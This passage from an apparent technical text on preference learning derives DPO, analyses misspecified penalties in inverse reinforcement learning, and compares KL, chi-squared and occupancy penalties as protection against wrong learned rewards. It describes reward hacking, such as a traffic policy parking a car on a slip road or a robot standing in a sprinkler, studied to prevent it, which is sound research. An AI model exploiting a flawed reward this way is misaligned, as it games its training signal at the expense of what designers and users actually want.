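$$\mathcal L(\pi)=-\mathbb E\Big[\ln\sigma\Big(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y^w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y^l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l\mid x)}\Big)\Big],$$

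where $y^w$ is the winner and $y^l$ the loser. Training needs no reward model and no sampling from the policy. The cancellation does require both responses to answer the same prompt. A comparison between answers to different prompts would bring $Z$ back.

If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest when $\beta$ times the policy's log-odds between them equals their reward gap. With a small $\beta$, the policy therefore favours the preferred response more strongly than the labellers do, as it does under the tilting formula.

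Subtracting $\beta\ln Z(x)$ from any reward function puts it in log-ratio form without changing the preferences or the optimal policy, so assuming this form loses no generality. With fully flexible networks and exact optimisation, DPO therefore reaches the same policy as fitting a reward and then solving the regularised problem. With limited data, the two methods can produce different policies (see the section after next).

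The DPO gradient raises the log probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. It gives more weight to comparisons that the current policy ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

### What the tokens' log ratios mean

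*From r to Q* repeats the derivation one token at a time. With $\gamma=1$, each token's reward is its scaled log ratio, $\beta\ln(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, plus $v(s_t)-v(s_{t+1})$. Over a whole response, every value except $v(s_0)$ cancels, as in the multi-step tilting formula. The two responses being compared start from the same prompt, so $v(s_0)$ cancels between them and the loss is unchanged. The token-level derivation also shows that if the whole reward arrives at the end, an earlier token's scaled log ratio is how much that token raises or lowers the value of the text so far.

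They illustrated this with a summary of a post about a job offer. After they changed the salary to 250,000 and the job to a management position, a DPO model gave low scores to the altered words and scored the rest much as before. This is a promising sign that DPO can locate errors from judgements of whole responses, but it rests on a few examples. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) uses DPO to estimate token-level rewards and notes that the quality of the estimates depends on the training data.

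A token's log ratio is still not its reward. Any two token-level rewards with the same total for every complete response differ only by shaping, so comparisons of complete responses cannot show which token the reward comes from.

The log ratios also explain why DPO often makes the winning responses less likely during training. Averaged over responses from the reference, the log ratio equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which is negative once the policy differs from the reference. Developers often train the reference on the winning responses first, so those responses resemble typical samples from it, and their average log ratio falls too. The lost probability goes to other responses, including some that no labeller has compared.

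### When the assumed penalty is wrong

For any $\beta$ and any reference policy that allows every action, each policy with positive probabilities is optimal for some reward, so a single policy cannot disprove the assumption of optimality. Testing that assumption requires a further restriction, such as requiring one reward to explain behaviour in two environments.

Suppose a policy gives two responses with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The reward gap that an observer infers depends on the assumed penalty.

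| Assumed $\beta$ | Assumed reference | Inferred lead of the first response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.99, 0.01 | −2.40 |

A wrong $\beta$ multiplies every inferred reward difference by the same factor, which leaves the ranking intact but matters if someone reuses the reward. If the true $\beta$ was 0.1 and the observer assumed 1, the inferred differences are ten times too large, and training a new model on the inferred rewards at $\beta=0.1$ has the same effect as training on the correct rewards at $\beta=0.01$. A wrong reference can reverse the ranking, because the observer attributes to the reward a tendency that the original model already had.

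Assuming the wrong type of penalty distorts the differences between inferred rewards unevenly. The previous section described a common implementation that in effect penalises the KL divergence in the opposite direction. In the three-response example, the learned rewards are 0, 1 and 3, but an observer who applies the usual inversion to the optimum for that penalty at $\beta=2$ infers 0, 0.79 and 7.4.

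In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that, for a policy that is optimal with an entropy bonus, a wrong weight on the bonus is the only misspecification under which the inferred reward is sure to rank all policies correctly. If the aim is only to find the best policy, assuming a softmax of ordinary action values is safer, because it only requires that the agent's most likely action in each state be the best one. The assumption of exact optimality is not robust to any misspecification, and *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) places the entropy-regularised model between these two in robustness.

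Errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can be much worse. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Shaping shows why. A shaping term built for $\gamma$ cancels under $\gamma$, but under another discount factor $\gamma'$ it leaves behind

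$$(\gamma'-\gamma)\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t(\gamma')^t\,\Phi(s_{t+1})\Big].$$

Since $\Phi$ can be arbitrarily large, this remainder can be much larger than the true reward, however close the two discount factors are. The same argument limits how useful a correctly inferred reward is in a new environment. These are worst cases over all rewards that fit the behaviour, and a method that favours small rewards or knows the reward of one action may do far better. The worst cases still matter when the behaviour comes from people, who appear to discount the future in a way that no single $\gamma$ describes.

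Many of these mistakes cannot occur when DPO trains a model to write single responses, because the developer chooses $\beta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the transitions are known and $\gamma=1$. Inferring a reward from a model trained with PPO is riskier, since training may have stopped before the policy reached the optimum. Suppose the optimal policy gives two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference gives them equal probabilities. If training stops at 0.7 and 0.3, the inferred reward gap at $\beta=1$ is 0.85 instead of 2.20. Even a perfect inversion recovers only the reward used in training. In the three-response example, it would put the overrated response 3 points above the first, although its true reward is 2 points below.

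## Regularisation as protection against a wrong reward

A KL penalty can also be interpreted as caution about the reward. For any fixed policy, the penalised objective equals the least the policy could earn if an adversary could change the reward within certain limits. This guarantees a minimum true reward, but only if the learned reward's errors fall within those limits.

### The worst case behind a KL penalty

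Treat the whole response as one action. The shortfall identity implies that no policy scores above the optimum of a KL-regularised problem, whatever the reward is. Putting an arbitrary function $\Delta(y)$ in the place of $\hat r$ therefore gives, for every policy,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Delta]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\le\;\beta\ln\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big].$$

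The two sides are equal when $\Delta=\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Moving the terms around and adding $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\min_\Delta\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r-\Delta]+\beta\ln\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big]\Big\}.$$

The adversary subtracts $\Delta$ from the reward, and the last term penalises it for doing so. This amounts to applying the Legendre–Fenchel transform to the policy regulariser twice. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) derive the same duality for a wide family of regularisers, including KL divergence and Tsallis entropy, in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*.

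Now let $\Delta=\hat r-r$, the actual error in the learned reward. The minimum is no larger than the value at this particular $\Delta$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\beta\ln\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{(\hat r-r)/\beta}\big].$$

If the last term is zero or less, the policy's true reward is at least its penalised score. Brekelmans and colleagues call the rewards that meet this condition the robust set. If the term is positive, the guaranteed reward is lower than the penalised score by that amount.

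In the three-response example, the learned rewards are 0, 1 and 3 and the true rewards are 0, 1 and −2, so the error is $(0,0,5)$. At $\beta=1$ the optimal policy has a penalised score of 0.52. Subtracting the error term, $\ln(0.99+0.01\,e^5)=0.91$, guarantees an expected true reward of at least −0.38. The policy's expected true reward is 0.229, so the guarantee holds, but it is of little use because the reference policy's is 0.270. The guarantee exceeds 0.270 only when $\beta$ is above about 12, and then by less than 0.001, although the policy outperforms the reference once $\beta$ exceeds 1.13.

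The guarantee is loose because the adversary's best move differs from the actual error. Against the optimal policy at $\beta=1$, the adversary would lower the reward of the third response by 2.48 and the second by 0.48, and raise the first by 0.52. All three responses would then have a reward of 0.52, so the agent would have no reason to prefer one over another. Brekelmans and colleagues show that this indifference holds in every state under a KL penalty. They illustrate it with a grid world in which an agent collects a pill worth 5 and loses 1 for stepping in water. When the agent is next to the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving towards it and raises the reward for moving towards the water.

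The guarantee also depends on how the penalty is written. An entropy bonus and a KL penalty to a uniform reference give the same policy here, but the bonus is added to the reward. Suppose a policy gives two responses with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With an entropy bonus at $\beta=1$, its score is 1.225, although it earns only 0.9. The score is therefore not a lower bound on the reward the policy earns, even when the learned reward is right. According to Brekelmans and colleagues, earlier work that used the entropy form suggested that regularised policies were not robust to their own training reward, and that stronger regularisation could make robustness worse. Writing the penalty as a divergence reverses both conclusions.

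### Errors that cost little

The loss from a reward error $\Delta$ is the KL smooth maximum of $\Delta$ under the reference policy. It lies between the average error on the reference policy's responses, which it approaches as $\beta$ grows, and the largest error, which it approaches as $\beta$ shrinks. The table shows the loss at $\beta=1$ when the reward model overrates some responses by a fixed amount and scores the rest correctly.

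| Reference probability of the overrated responses | Overrated by 1 | By 5 | By 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 4.31 | 9.31 |
| 0.01 | 0.017 | 0.91 | 5.40 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.015 | 1.16 |

An error of size $D$ on responses with total reference probability $p$ causes little loss as long as $D$ is well below $\beta\ln(1/p)$. At $\beta=1$ this threshold is 4.6 for $p=0.01$ and 9.2 for $p=0.0001$, and halving $\beta$ halves it. The penalty therefore protects against moderate errors on rare responses, but it gives almost no protection against errors on ordinary ones. A reward model that overrates half of all typical responses by five points causes a loss of nearly five points.

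A learned reward is also likely to be most wrong on rare responses. The threshold grows only logarithmically as responses become rarer, so an error that grows faster than this is harmful at any $\beta$.

Wang and colleagues tie their allowance for reward error to the measured KL divergence because of the same inequality. If $\Delta$ is the absolute error $|\hat r-r|$, the error under a policy is at most $\beta$ times the policy's KL divergence from the reference, plus an unknown term that does not change during training.

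### Several steps and uncertain transitions

With many steps, the inequality applies in each state. The guarantee falls by $\beta\ln\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)}[e^{\Delta(s,a)/\beta}]$ at every step, with later steps discounted. This term averages over the reference policy's actions, but in the states that the trained policy visits. If $\hat r$ overrates every action in a state by two points, each visit by the trained policy lowers the guarantee by two points before discounting, however rarely the reference policy goes there.

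Robust MDPs address the same problem. The designer specifies a set of possible rewards and transition probabilities, and the agent maximises its worst-case value over that set. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) proves that a regularised MDP is a robust MDP in which only the reward is uncertain. For instance, suppose the errors in the rewards of a state's actions form a vector of Euclidean length at most $\alpha_r$. In the worst case, these errors lower the expected reward in that state by $\alpha_r\|\pi(\cdot\mid s)\|_2$, where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared action probabilities. With two actions, a policy that always takes the same one loses $\alpha_r$, while an even mixture loses about $0.71\,\alpha_r$.

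For a KL penalty, Derman and colleagues find a set that lets the adversary lower each action's reward by at most $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. This set changes with the policy, so it is hard to interpret as a belief about where the reward model is wrong. Brekelmans and colleagues derive a larger set that is the same for every policy.

Uncertain transitions need a further penalty. An error in the transition probabilities matters in proportion to the values of the states that the agent may reach, so the size of the penalty has to depend on the value function $v$. If the transition errors in a state have length at most $\alpha_P$, the total penalty is

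$$\|\pi(\cdot\mid s)\|_2\,\big(\alpha_r+\gamma\,\alpha_P\,\|v\|_2\big).$$

Derman and colleagues call the resulting problem twice regularised, because the penalty depends on both the policy and the values. A penalty on the policy alone cannot replace the term that depends on the values, since the same policy needs a larger penalty when the next-state values are larger in magnitude.

The value-dependent term also makes the Bellman equation harder to solve. The operator is guaranteed to be a contraction only if $\alpha_P$ is below $(1-\gamma)/(\gamma\sqrt{|S|})$, and a second limit on $\alpha_P$ ensures that raising the values never lowers the result. With 100 states and $\gamma=0.99$, the first limit is about 0.001. The formula is also conservative, because it allows changes after which the transition probabilities no longer sum to one. Adding a constant to every value therefore changes the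 penalty, even though the constant doesn't alter the effect of any change that keeps the sum at one.

In exchange, the agent avoids solving a worst-case problem at every update. On a five-by-five grid, the twice-regularised operator evaluated a policy in 0.02 seconds, while standard robust optimisation took 54.8 seconds to reach the same values. When a language model writes a single response, the transitions are known, so the regulariser needs only the reward term, but it may also need the transition term for an agent whose tools or users respond unpredictably.

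An older method uses the same mathematics for a different purpose. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Smirnova, Dohmatob and Mary, 2019) lets the adversary change the agent's action probabilities within a KL limit that shrinks as a state is visited more often. This guards against errors in estimated values during learning. More experience removes those errors, but it does not correct a wrong reward.

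### Assuming a correlation instead of a set of errors

The KL guarantee depends on an exponential average of the error, which a designer can rarely estimate. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) makes the simpler assumption that the designer's chosen reward has a positive correlation $\rho$ with the true reward over the state–action pairs that the reference policy visits. This should hold because designers choose a reward that tracks what they want in the behaviour they have in mind. The two rewards may differ without limit on other pairs.

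They say that reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a reward earns less true reward than the reference policy. In one of their examples, a traffic simulator, the learned objective is the average speed of all cars and the true objective is a short commute. Among human-like drivers, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. A policy trained on speed alone parks a car on the motorway slip road, which keeps the main road fast but leaves the cars behind the parked one waiting forever.

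Let $R(\pi)$ and $\hat R(\pi)$ be the averages of $r$ and $\hat r$ under the policy's occupancy measure $d^\pi$, and let $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_{\hat r}$ be their standard deviations under the reference's occupancy measure, $d^{\text{ref}}$. For any policy that visits only state–action pairs that the reference also visits, Laidlaw and colleagues prove

$$\frac{R(\pi)-R(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_r}\;\ge\;\frac1\rho\left[\frac{\hat R(\pi)-\hat R(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_{\hat r}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(d^\pi\,\|\,d^{\text{ref}})}\right],$$

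where the chi-squared divergence is

$$\chi^2(d^\pi\,\|\,d^{\text{ref}})=\sum_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)^2}{d^{\text{ref}}(s,a)}-1.$$

To prove the bound, we rescale the true and learned rewards to $z$ and $\hat z$, which have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference. The part of the learned reward that the true reward does not explain, $\hat z-\rho z$, has mean 0 and variance $1-\rho^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the weights from $d^{\text{ref}}$ to $d^\pi$ changes the average of any function by at most its standard deviation under $d^{\text{ref}}$ times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. Applying this to $\hat z-\rho z$ and solving for the average of $z$ gives the bound.

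Maximising the right-hand side is the same as maximising

$$\hat R(\pi)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(d^\pi\,\|\,d^{\text{ref}})},\qquad \lambda=\sigma_{\hat r}\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

The penalty is the square root of the divergence, and the assumed correlation fixes its coefficient. A perfectly correlated reward needs no penalty.

In the three-response example $\rho$ is 0.54. The table applies both guarantees to the KL-regularised optima. The reference policy earns 0.270.

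| $\beta$ | Guarantee from KL duality | Guarantee from correlation | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.74 | −1.22 | −0.862 |
| 1 | −0.38 | 0.227 | 0.229 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.308 | 0.318 |
| 5 | 0.264 | 0.287 | 0.296 |

The correlation bound is much tighter here, and at $\beta=2$ it proves that the policy improves on the reference. The policy that directly maximises Laidlaw and colleagues' objective gives the three responses probabilities of 0, 0.893 and 0.107 and earns 0.678, more than twice the best result at any $\beta$. Under this objective's penalty, the ratio of a response's probability to its reference probability grows linearly with $\hat r$, rather than exponentially as it does under a KL penalty. The policy can therefore drop the first response without putting most of its probability on the third.

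That result requires the right value of $\rho$. If the designer assumed a correlation of 0.9, the coefficient would be about half as large and the optimal policy would earn 0.153, which is reward hacking by the definition above. Estimating $\rho$ requires some judgements of true reward on samples from the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if the mean squared error of $\hat r$ on such samples is at most $\epsilon$ times the variance of $r$, then $\rho$ is at least $1-\epsilon$. Comparisons of responses to the same prompt do not directly give an estimate of $\rho$, because they leave the zero point of each prompt's reward arbitrary, and $\rho$ depends on differences between prompts.

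It may also be impossible to raise the bound above zero. For every $\rho$ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct problems in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a positive bound. Much of the variation in $\hat r$ in these problems is between states whose probabilities the agent cannot change. The bound then justifies only staying with the reference policy. This cannot happen with a single prompt and a positive $\rho$, because shifting a little probability in proportion to $\hat r$ always makes the bound positive.

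### Penalising the states that a policy reaches

The bound uses the divergence between occupancy measures, while the usual RLHF penalty uses the divergence between action probabilities. The difference matters when a small change in behaviour has lasting effects. Suppose one action leads to a trap the agent cannot escape. The reference policy takes this action with probability 0.001 at each step, and the trained policy takes it with probability 0.01. The KL divergence is only 0.014 nats per step, but the chance of being trapped within 100 steps rises from 9.5% to 63%.

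The agent incurs 0.014 nats at each step until it is trapped, which adds up to 0.89 nats on average over 100 steps. But the expected time in the trap rises from about 5 steps to 37. If the learned reward is one point a step higher in the trap, the policy gains 32 points for a total penalty of $0.89\,\beta$, so the change raises the regularised objective whenever $\beta$ is below about 35. In a longer episode the gain keeps growing, while the average total penalty cannot exceed $1.41\,\beta$, because the two policies no longer differ once the agent is trapped.

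Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any correlation below 1 and almost any penalty on action probabilities, there is a problem in which some policy raises the penalised objective and lowers the true reward. Their construction has one state where the true reward is 1 and the learned reward is −1, and a second state, which the policy cannot leave, where these are reversed. The trained policy moves to the second state twice as fast as the reference policy. With $\rho=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the average learned reward rises by 0.083 and the average true reward falls by the same amount, while the average KL penalty is only $0.0003\,\beta$. The chi-squared penalty on state visits is 0.144, so the change lowers the occupancy objective.

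The theorem shows that for any fixed penalty, a long enough horizon makes the penalty ineffective. A designer who knows the horizon could make $\beta$ large enough for that problem, but a large $\beta$ also blocks harmless changes in every other state.

When a language model writes one response, a policy cannot reach an unusual text without choosing unusual tokens, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in this setting the KL divergence between action probabilities equals the KL divergence between occupancy measures up to a constant factor. They expect the two to differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

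### Tests in five environments

An occupancy measure has no simple formula in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it by training a second network to tell the trained policy's state–action pairs from the reference's. An ideal network of this kind outputs the logarithm of the ratio $d^\pi/d^{\text{ref}}$. Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), subtracts a multiple of the estimated ratio from each reward and then runs PPO.

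They compared penalties in five environments:

- **Traffic** is the slip-road problem. The reference policy imitates a standard model of human driving.
- **Pandemic** sets lockdown levels in a simulated outbreak. The learned reward leaves out the political cost of restrictions. The reference imitates a mixture of hand-written and real government strategies.
- **Glucose** gives insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The learned reward counts the price of insulin, and the true reward measures the risk to health. The reference imitates a conventional controller.
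- **RLHF** trains a 1.4-billion-parameter language model against a reward model with 70 million parameters. A reward model with 8 billion parameters stands in for the true reward.
- **Tomato** is a grid world in which a robot waters plants. Standing in a sprinkler makes every plant look watered and earns a high learned reward. The reference was trained on the true reward and takes a random action 10% of the time.

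The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best coefficient for each penalty. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands, and higher numbers are better.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Tomato |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
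| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended far below the reference policy. All four penalties prevented this collapse, but in the pandemic and glucose environments the action penalties did little better than the reference. For glucose, the occupancy penalties closed over four fifths of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward. One would expect them to help with this kind of problem, since slightly too little insulin at each step eventually moves a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

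The evidence for chi-squared over KL divergence is weaker. In RLHF the difference was 0.13, while the standard deviation between runs of the KL version was 0.27. In the pandemic environment, a KL penalty on states alone gave the best result, −10.24. Laidlaw and colleagues also picked each coefficient by the true reward it produced, which a developer could not do. But they report that the chi-squared and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of coefficients, which matters more in practice than the best score.

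### Optimising against every correlated reward

The correlation bound allows for more than the worst case. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the exact minimum over all rewards that have correlation $\rho$ with $\hat r$ and a fixed mean and variance under the reference. Up to constants, the policy should then maximise

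$$\rho\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\hat z]-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(d^\pi\,\|\,d^{\text{ref}})-\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\hat z]^2}.$$

The new term removes the part of the divergence that comes from raising the learned reward, leaving only movement in other directions. In the three-response example, the optimal policy under this objective achieves 0.719, compared with 0.678 under the simpler penalty. The example overstates the method's benefit, because with three responses only two rewards satisfy all the conditions, and one of them is the true reward.

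They criticise ORPO, not KL penalties. They argue that ORPO's guarantee against an adversarial reward is weak, and that its second network gets too few training steps to recognise state–action pairs that the reference policy never visits, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad. Training that network for longer, without changing ORPO's objective, sharply reduced visits to these pairs and improved worst-case performance, so some of ORPO's weakness came from estimation error.

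In the same five environments, Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than ORPO and competitive true rewards. The first result is partly expected, because their method maximises the worst-case return. As a more independent test, they drew 1,000 possible rewards at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic environments. Their policies had higher average returns than ORPO's over a wide range of correlations, and the returns varied less. A variant that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features did well when the features were right, but lost its advantage when the true reward depended on other features.

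Choosing $\rho$ remains difficult. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose. This avoids using the true reward, but each value of $\rho$ defines a different worst case, and they acknowledge that it is unclear which worst case is meaningful.

Wang and colleagues criticise staying near a reference policy. They argue that it can suppress valuable improvements and leaves open what the policy should optimise. They also reject the usual robust alternative, which maximises the worst-case reward. When the reward errors for a prompt have a limited total size, this alternative amounts to penalising the probability of the most likely response, and the penalty is the same whether that response ranks first or last under $\hat r$. In their experiments, the worst-case method reached a peak true reward of 0.79,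 well below both ordinary PPO and their own regret-minimising method, which reached 1.43.

If $\hat r$ ranks all responses correctly and only the sizes of the gaps are wrong, minimising regret provably never gives less true reward than maximising the worst case. But over-optimisation is most damaging when the ranking is wrong. In the three-response example, the exact regret-minimising policy earns less than −0.33 whatever the allowance for error, because without a reference policy the method has no basis for treating the rare response's learned reward as less reliable than the others'.

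The experiments do not test the criticism directly either, since KL divergence was not a penalty in the training loss. The nearest comparison is BSPO, which discourages unusual responses and peaked at 0.96. Wang and colleagues also observe that every method can deteriorate after drifting too far from the initial policy. Part of their theory compares the robust methods only among policies that stay close to it.

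## Learning from limited preference data: coverage and stronger penalties

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on responses like those in its training data. Reinforcement learning changes which responses the policy produces, so a small error in testing can become a large error in use. The chi-squared divergence of the trained policy from the policy that generated the data limits how much the error can grow. A small KL divergence gives no comparable limit, which is the main theoretical argument for a stronger penalty.

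### How a small average error becomes a large one

In the three-response example, the reference policy assigns the responses probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and the reward model overrates only the third, by five points. Under the reference policy, the mean squared error is $0.01\times 25=0.25$, so the root-mean-square error is 0.5. The optimal policy under a KL penalty with $\beta=0.5$ produces the third response 59% of the time, and the average error under that policy is 2.93.

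To bound this growth, let $\Delta=\hat r-r$ be the reward error and $\varepsilon$ its root-mean-square size under the reference. For any policy,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Delta]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\Big[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\Delta\Big]\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big)^2\Big]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\Delta^2]}=\varepsilon\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

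The first step rewrites an average over the policy's responses as a weighted average over the reference's. This requires the reference to give positive probability to every response that the policy can give. The second step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the last uses the definition of the chi-squared divergence. The table shows the bound for the KL-regularised optima.

| $\beta$ | Growth factor $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ | Bound on average error | Actual average error |
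|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.06 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1.55 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 5.90 | 2.95 | 2.93 |

At $\beta=0.5$ the bound is almost exact, because the policy has moved most of its probability to the one response with an error.

A change in the prompts can have the same effect. Tang and colleagues bound the growth factor by the product of a prompt factor and a response factor. Suppose medical questions make up 1% of the labelled prompts but 25% of users' prompts. The prompt factor is then 2.6 even if the policy is identical to the reference, and no penalty on the policy can reduce it.

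### Coverage of one policy and of every policy

The quantity under the square root is a standard measure of coverage:

$$C^\pi=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big]=1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

A coefficient of 1 means the data come from the policy itself. Some papers instead use the largest ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is never smaller than the coefficient. For a policy that always gives the same response, both measures equal one over that response's reference probability. In the three-response example, these values are 1.43, 3.45 and 100.

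Suppose we want to do nearly as well as the policy that always gives the second response, which is the best one. Under a *single-policy* guarantee, the amount of data needed depends on that policy's coefficient, 3.45. Under an *all-policy* guarantee, it depends on the largest coefficient of any policy the algorithm might choose, which is 100 here. For a language model with an unrestricted policy, the largest coefficient is one over the probability of the least likely response, which is so large that an all-policy guarantee is useless in practice.

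Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example of an algorithm that needs all-policy coverage. Two actions have true rewards of 1 and 0, and each observation has normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. The dataset holds $N-1$ observations of the better action and one of the worse. An agent that picks the action with the higher average picks the worse one about 16% of the time, even when $N$ is very large. This happens because the worse action's single observation is sometimes far too high, even though the better action has almost perfect coverage, with a coefficient close to 1.

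The standard remedy is pessimism, subtracting a margin of error from each estimate before comparing them. With $N=1{,}000$ and 95% confidence, the paper's formula gives margins of 0.10 for the better action and 3.19 for the worse. The worse action is now chosen only if its one observation exceeds about 4.1, which happens in roughly 2 of every 100,000 datasets.

If each action's margin is at least as large as the error in its estimated reward, the chosen action's true reward falls short of the best action's by at most twice the best action's margin. This is because the best action's lowered estimate is at most two margins below its true reward. The chosen action's lowered estimate is at least that high, and its true reward is no lower than its lowered estimate. The bound doesn't depend on the other actions' margins, so single-policy coverage is enough.

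A developer can't usefully count how often each response occurs when almost every response in the data is unique. But the Cauchy–Schwarz bound gives a margin for a whole policy, $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}$, and a chi-squared penalty can serve as that margin.

### Why a KL penalty can be too weak

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, point out that a limit on the KL divergence still allows very large probability ratios. If the limit is $\kappa$ nats, a response that the policy gives with probability $p$ can be roughly $e^{\kappa/p}$ times as likely under the policy as under the reference. Suppose the reference gives a response about 4.5 times in a million, the trained policy gives it 10% of the time, and the other responses keep their relative probabilities. The KL divergence is only 0.9 nats, but the coverage coefficient is about 2,200, so a root-mean-square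 error of 0.01 can grow to 0.47.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) base their argument in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* on this mismatch. For rewards between 0 and $R$, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by as much as $e^{R/\beta}$. They propose adding a chi-squared term to the penalty, which reduces the largest multiple to about $1+R/\beta$. With $R=1$, keeping every multiple below 100 requires a $\beta$ of 0.22 under the KL penalty but only about 0.01 under theirs.

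A KL penalty with $\beta$ large enough to limit errors on rare responses also suppresses small but reliable differences between common ones. Suppose two responses are equally common under the reference, and one is better by 0.1. At $\beta=0.22$, the KL-regularised policy gives the better one only 61% of the time. Their penalty at $\beta=0.01$ gives it more than 99.9% of the time.

They illustrate this with four responses and $n$ comparisons. The first response has a reference probability of one half and a true reward of 0.5. The second and third each have a reference probability of $1/(2n)$, and one has a true reward of 1 and the other 0. The fourth has the remaining probability and a true reward of 0. The probability that no comparison includes either rare response does not shrink as $n$ grows. When this happens, the data cannot show which rare response is better, and the fitted reward may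 be higher for the worse one.

Suppose that happens with $n=1{,}000$. At $\beta=0.05$, the KL-regularised policy gives the worthless rare response 96% of the time and earns a true reward of 0.02. Adding the chi-squared term reduces that share to 0.5% and raises the true reward to 0.497, almost as much as the policy would earn by always giving the safe first response.

This version of the example is a little unfair to the KL penalty, because setting $\beta=0.145$ would give a reward of 0.47 and close most of the gap. Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate construction to show that no $\beta$ works well. In that construction, with the best $\beta$ for each method, the loss falls exponentially more slowly under a KL penalty than under the stronger penalty as the dataset grows. This is consistent with how the ratios scale, since keeping them below $n$ with a KL penalty means $\beta$ can fall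 only in proportion to $1/\ln n$.

The choice between the KL and chi-squared penalties hardly matters when the policy is close to the reference, because the KL divergence is then about half the chi-squared divergence. For the earlier policy, which gives two responses with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 instead of equally often, the KL divergence is 0.020 and the chi-squared divergence is 0.040. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) compares its guarantees for the two penalties and finds KL strictly worse in the worst case, but also notes that the two divergences stay close when the available policies cannot move far from the reference.

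### Three responses under a chi-squared penalty

With a penalty of $\lambda\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the optimal policy is

$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\Big(\frac{\hat r(y)-c}{2\lambda},\,0\Big),$$

where $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. As under the square-root penalty in the previous section, the ratio to the reference grows linearly with the learned reward, and responses with a low enough learned reward drop out. The last column of the table gives the true reward of the KL-regularised policy that has the same learned reward.

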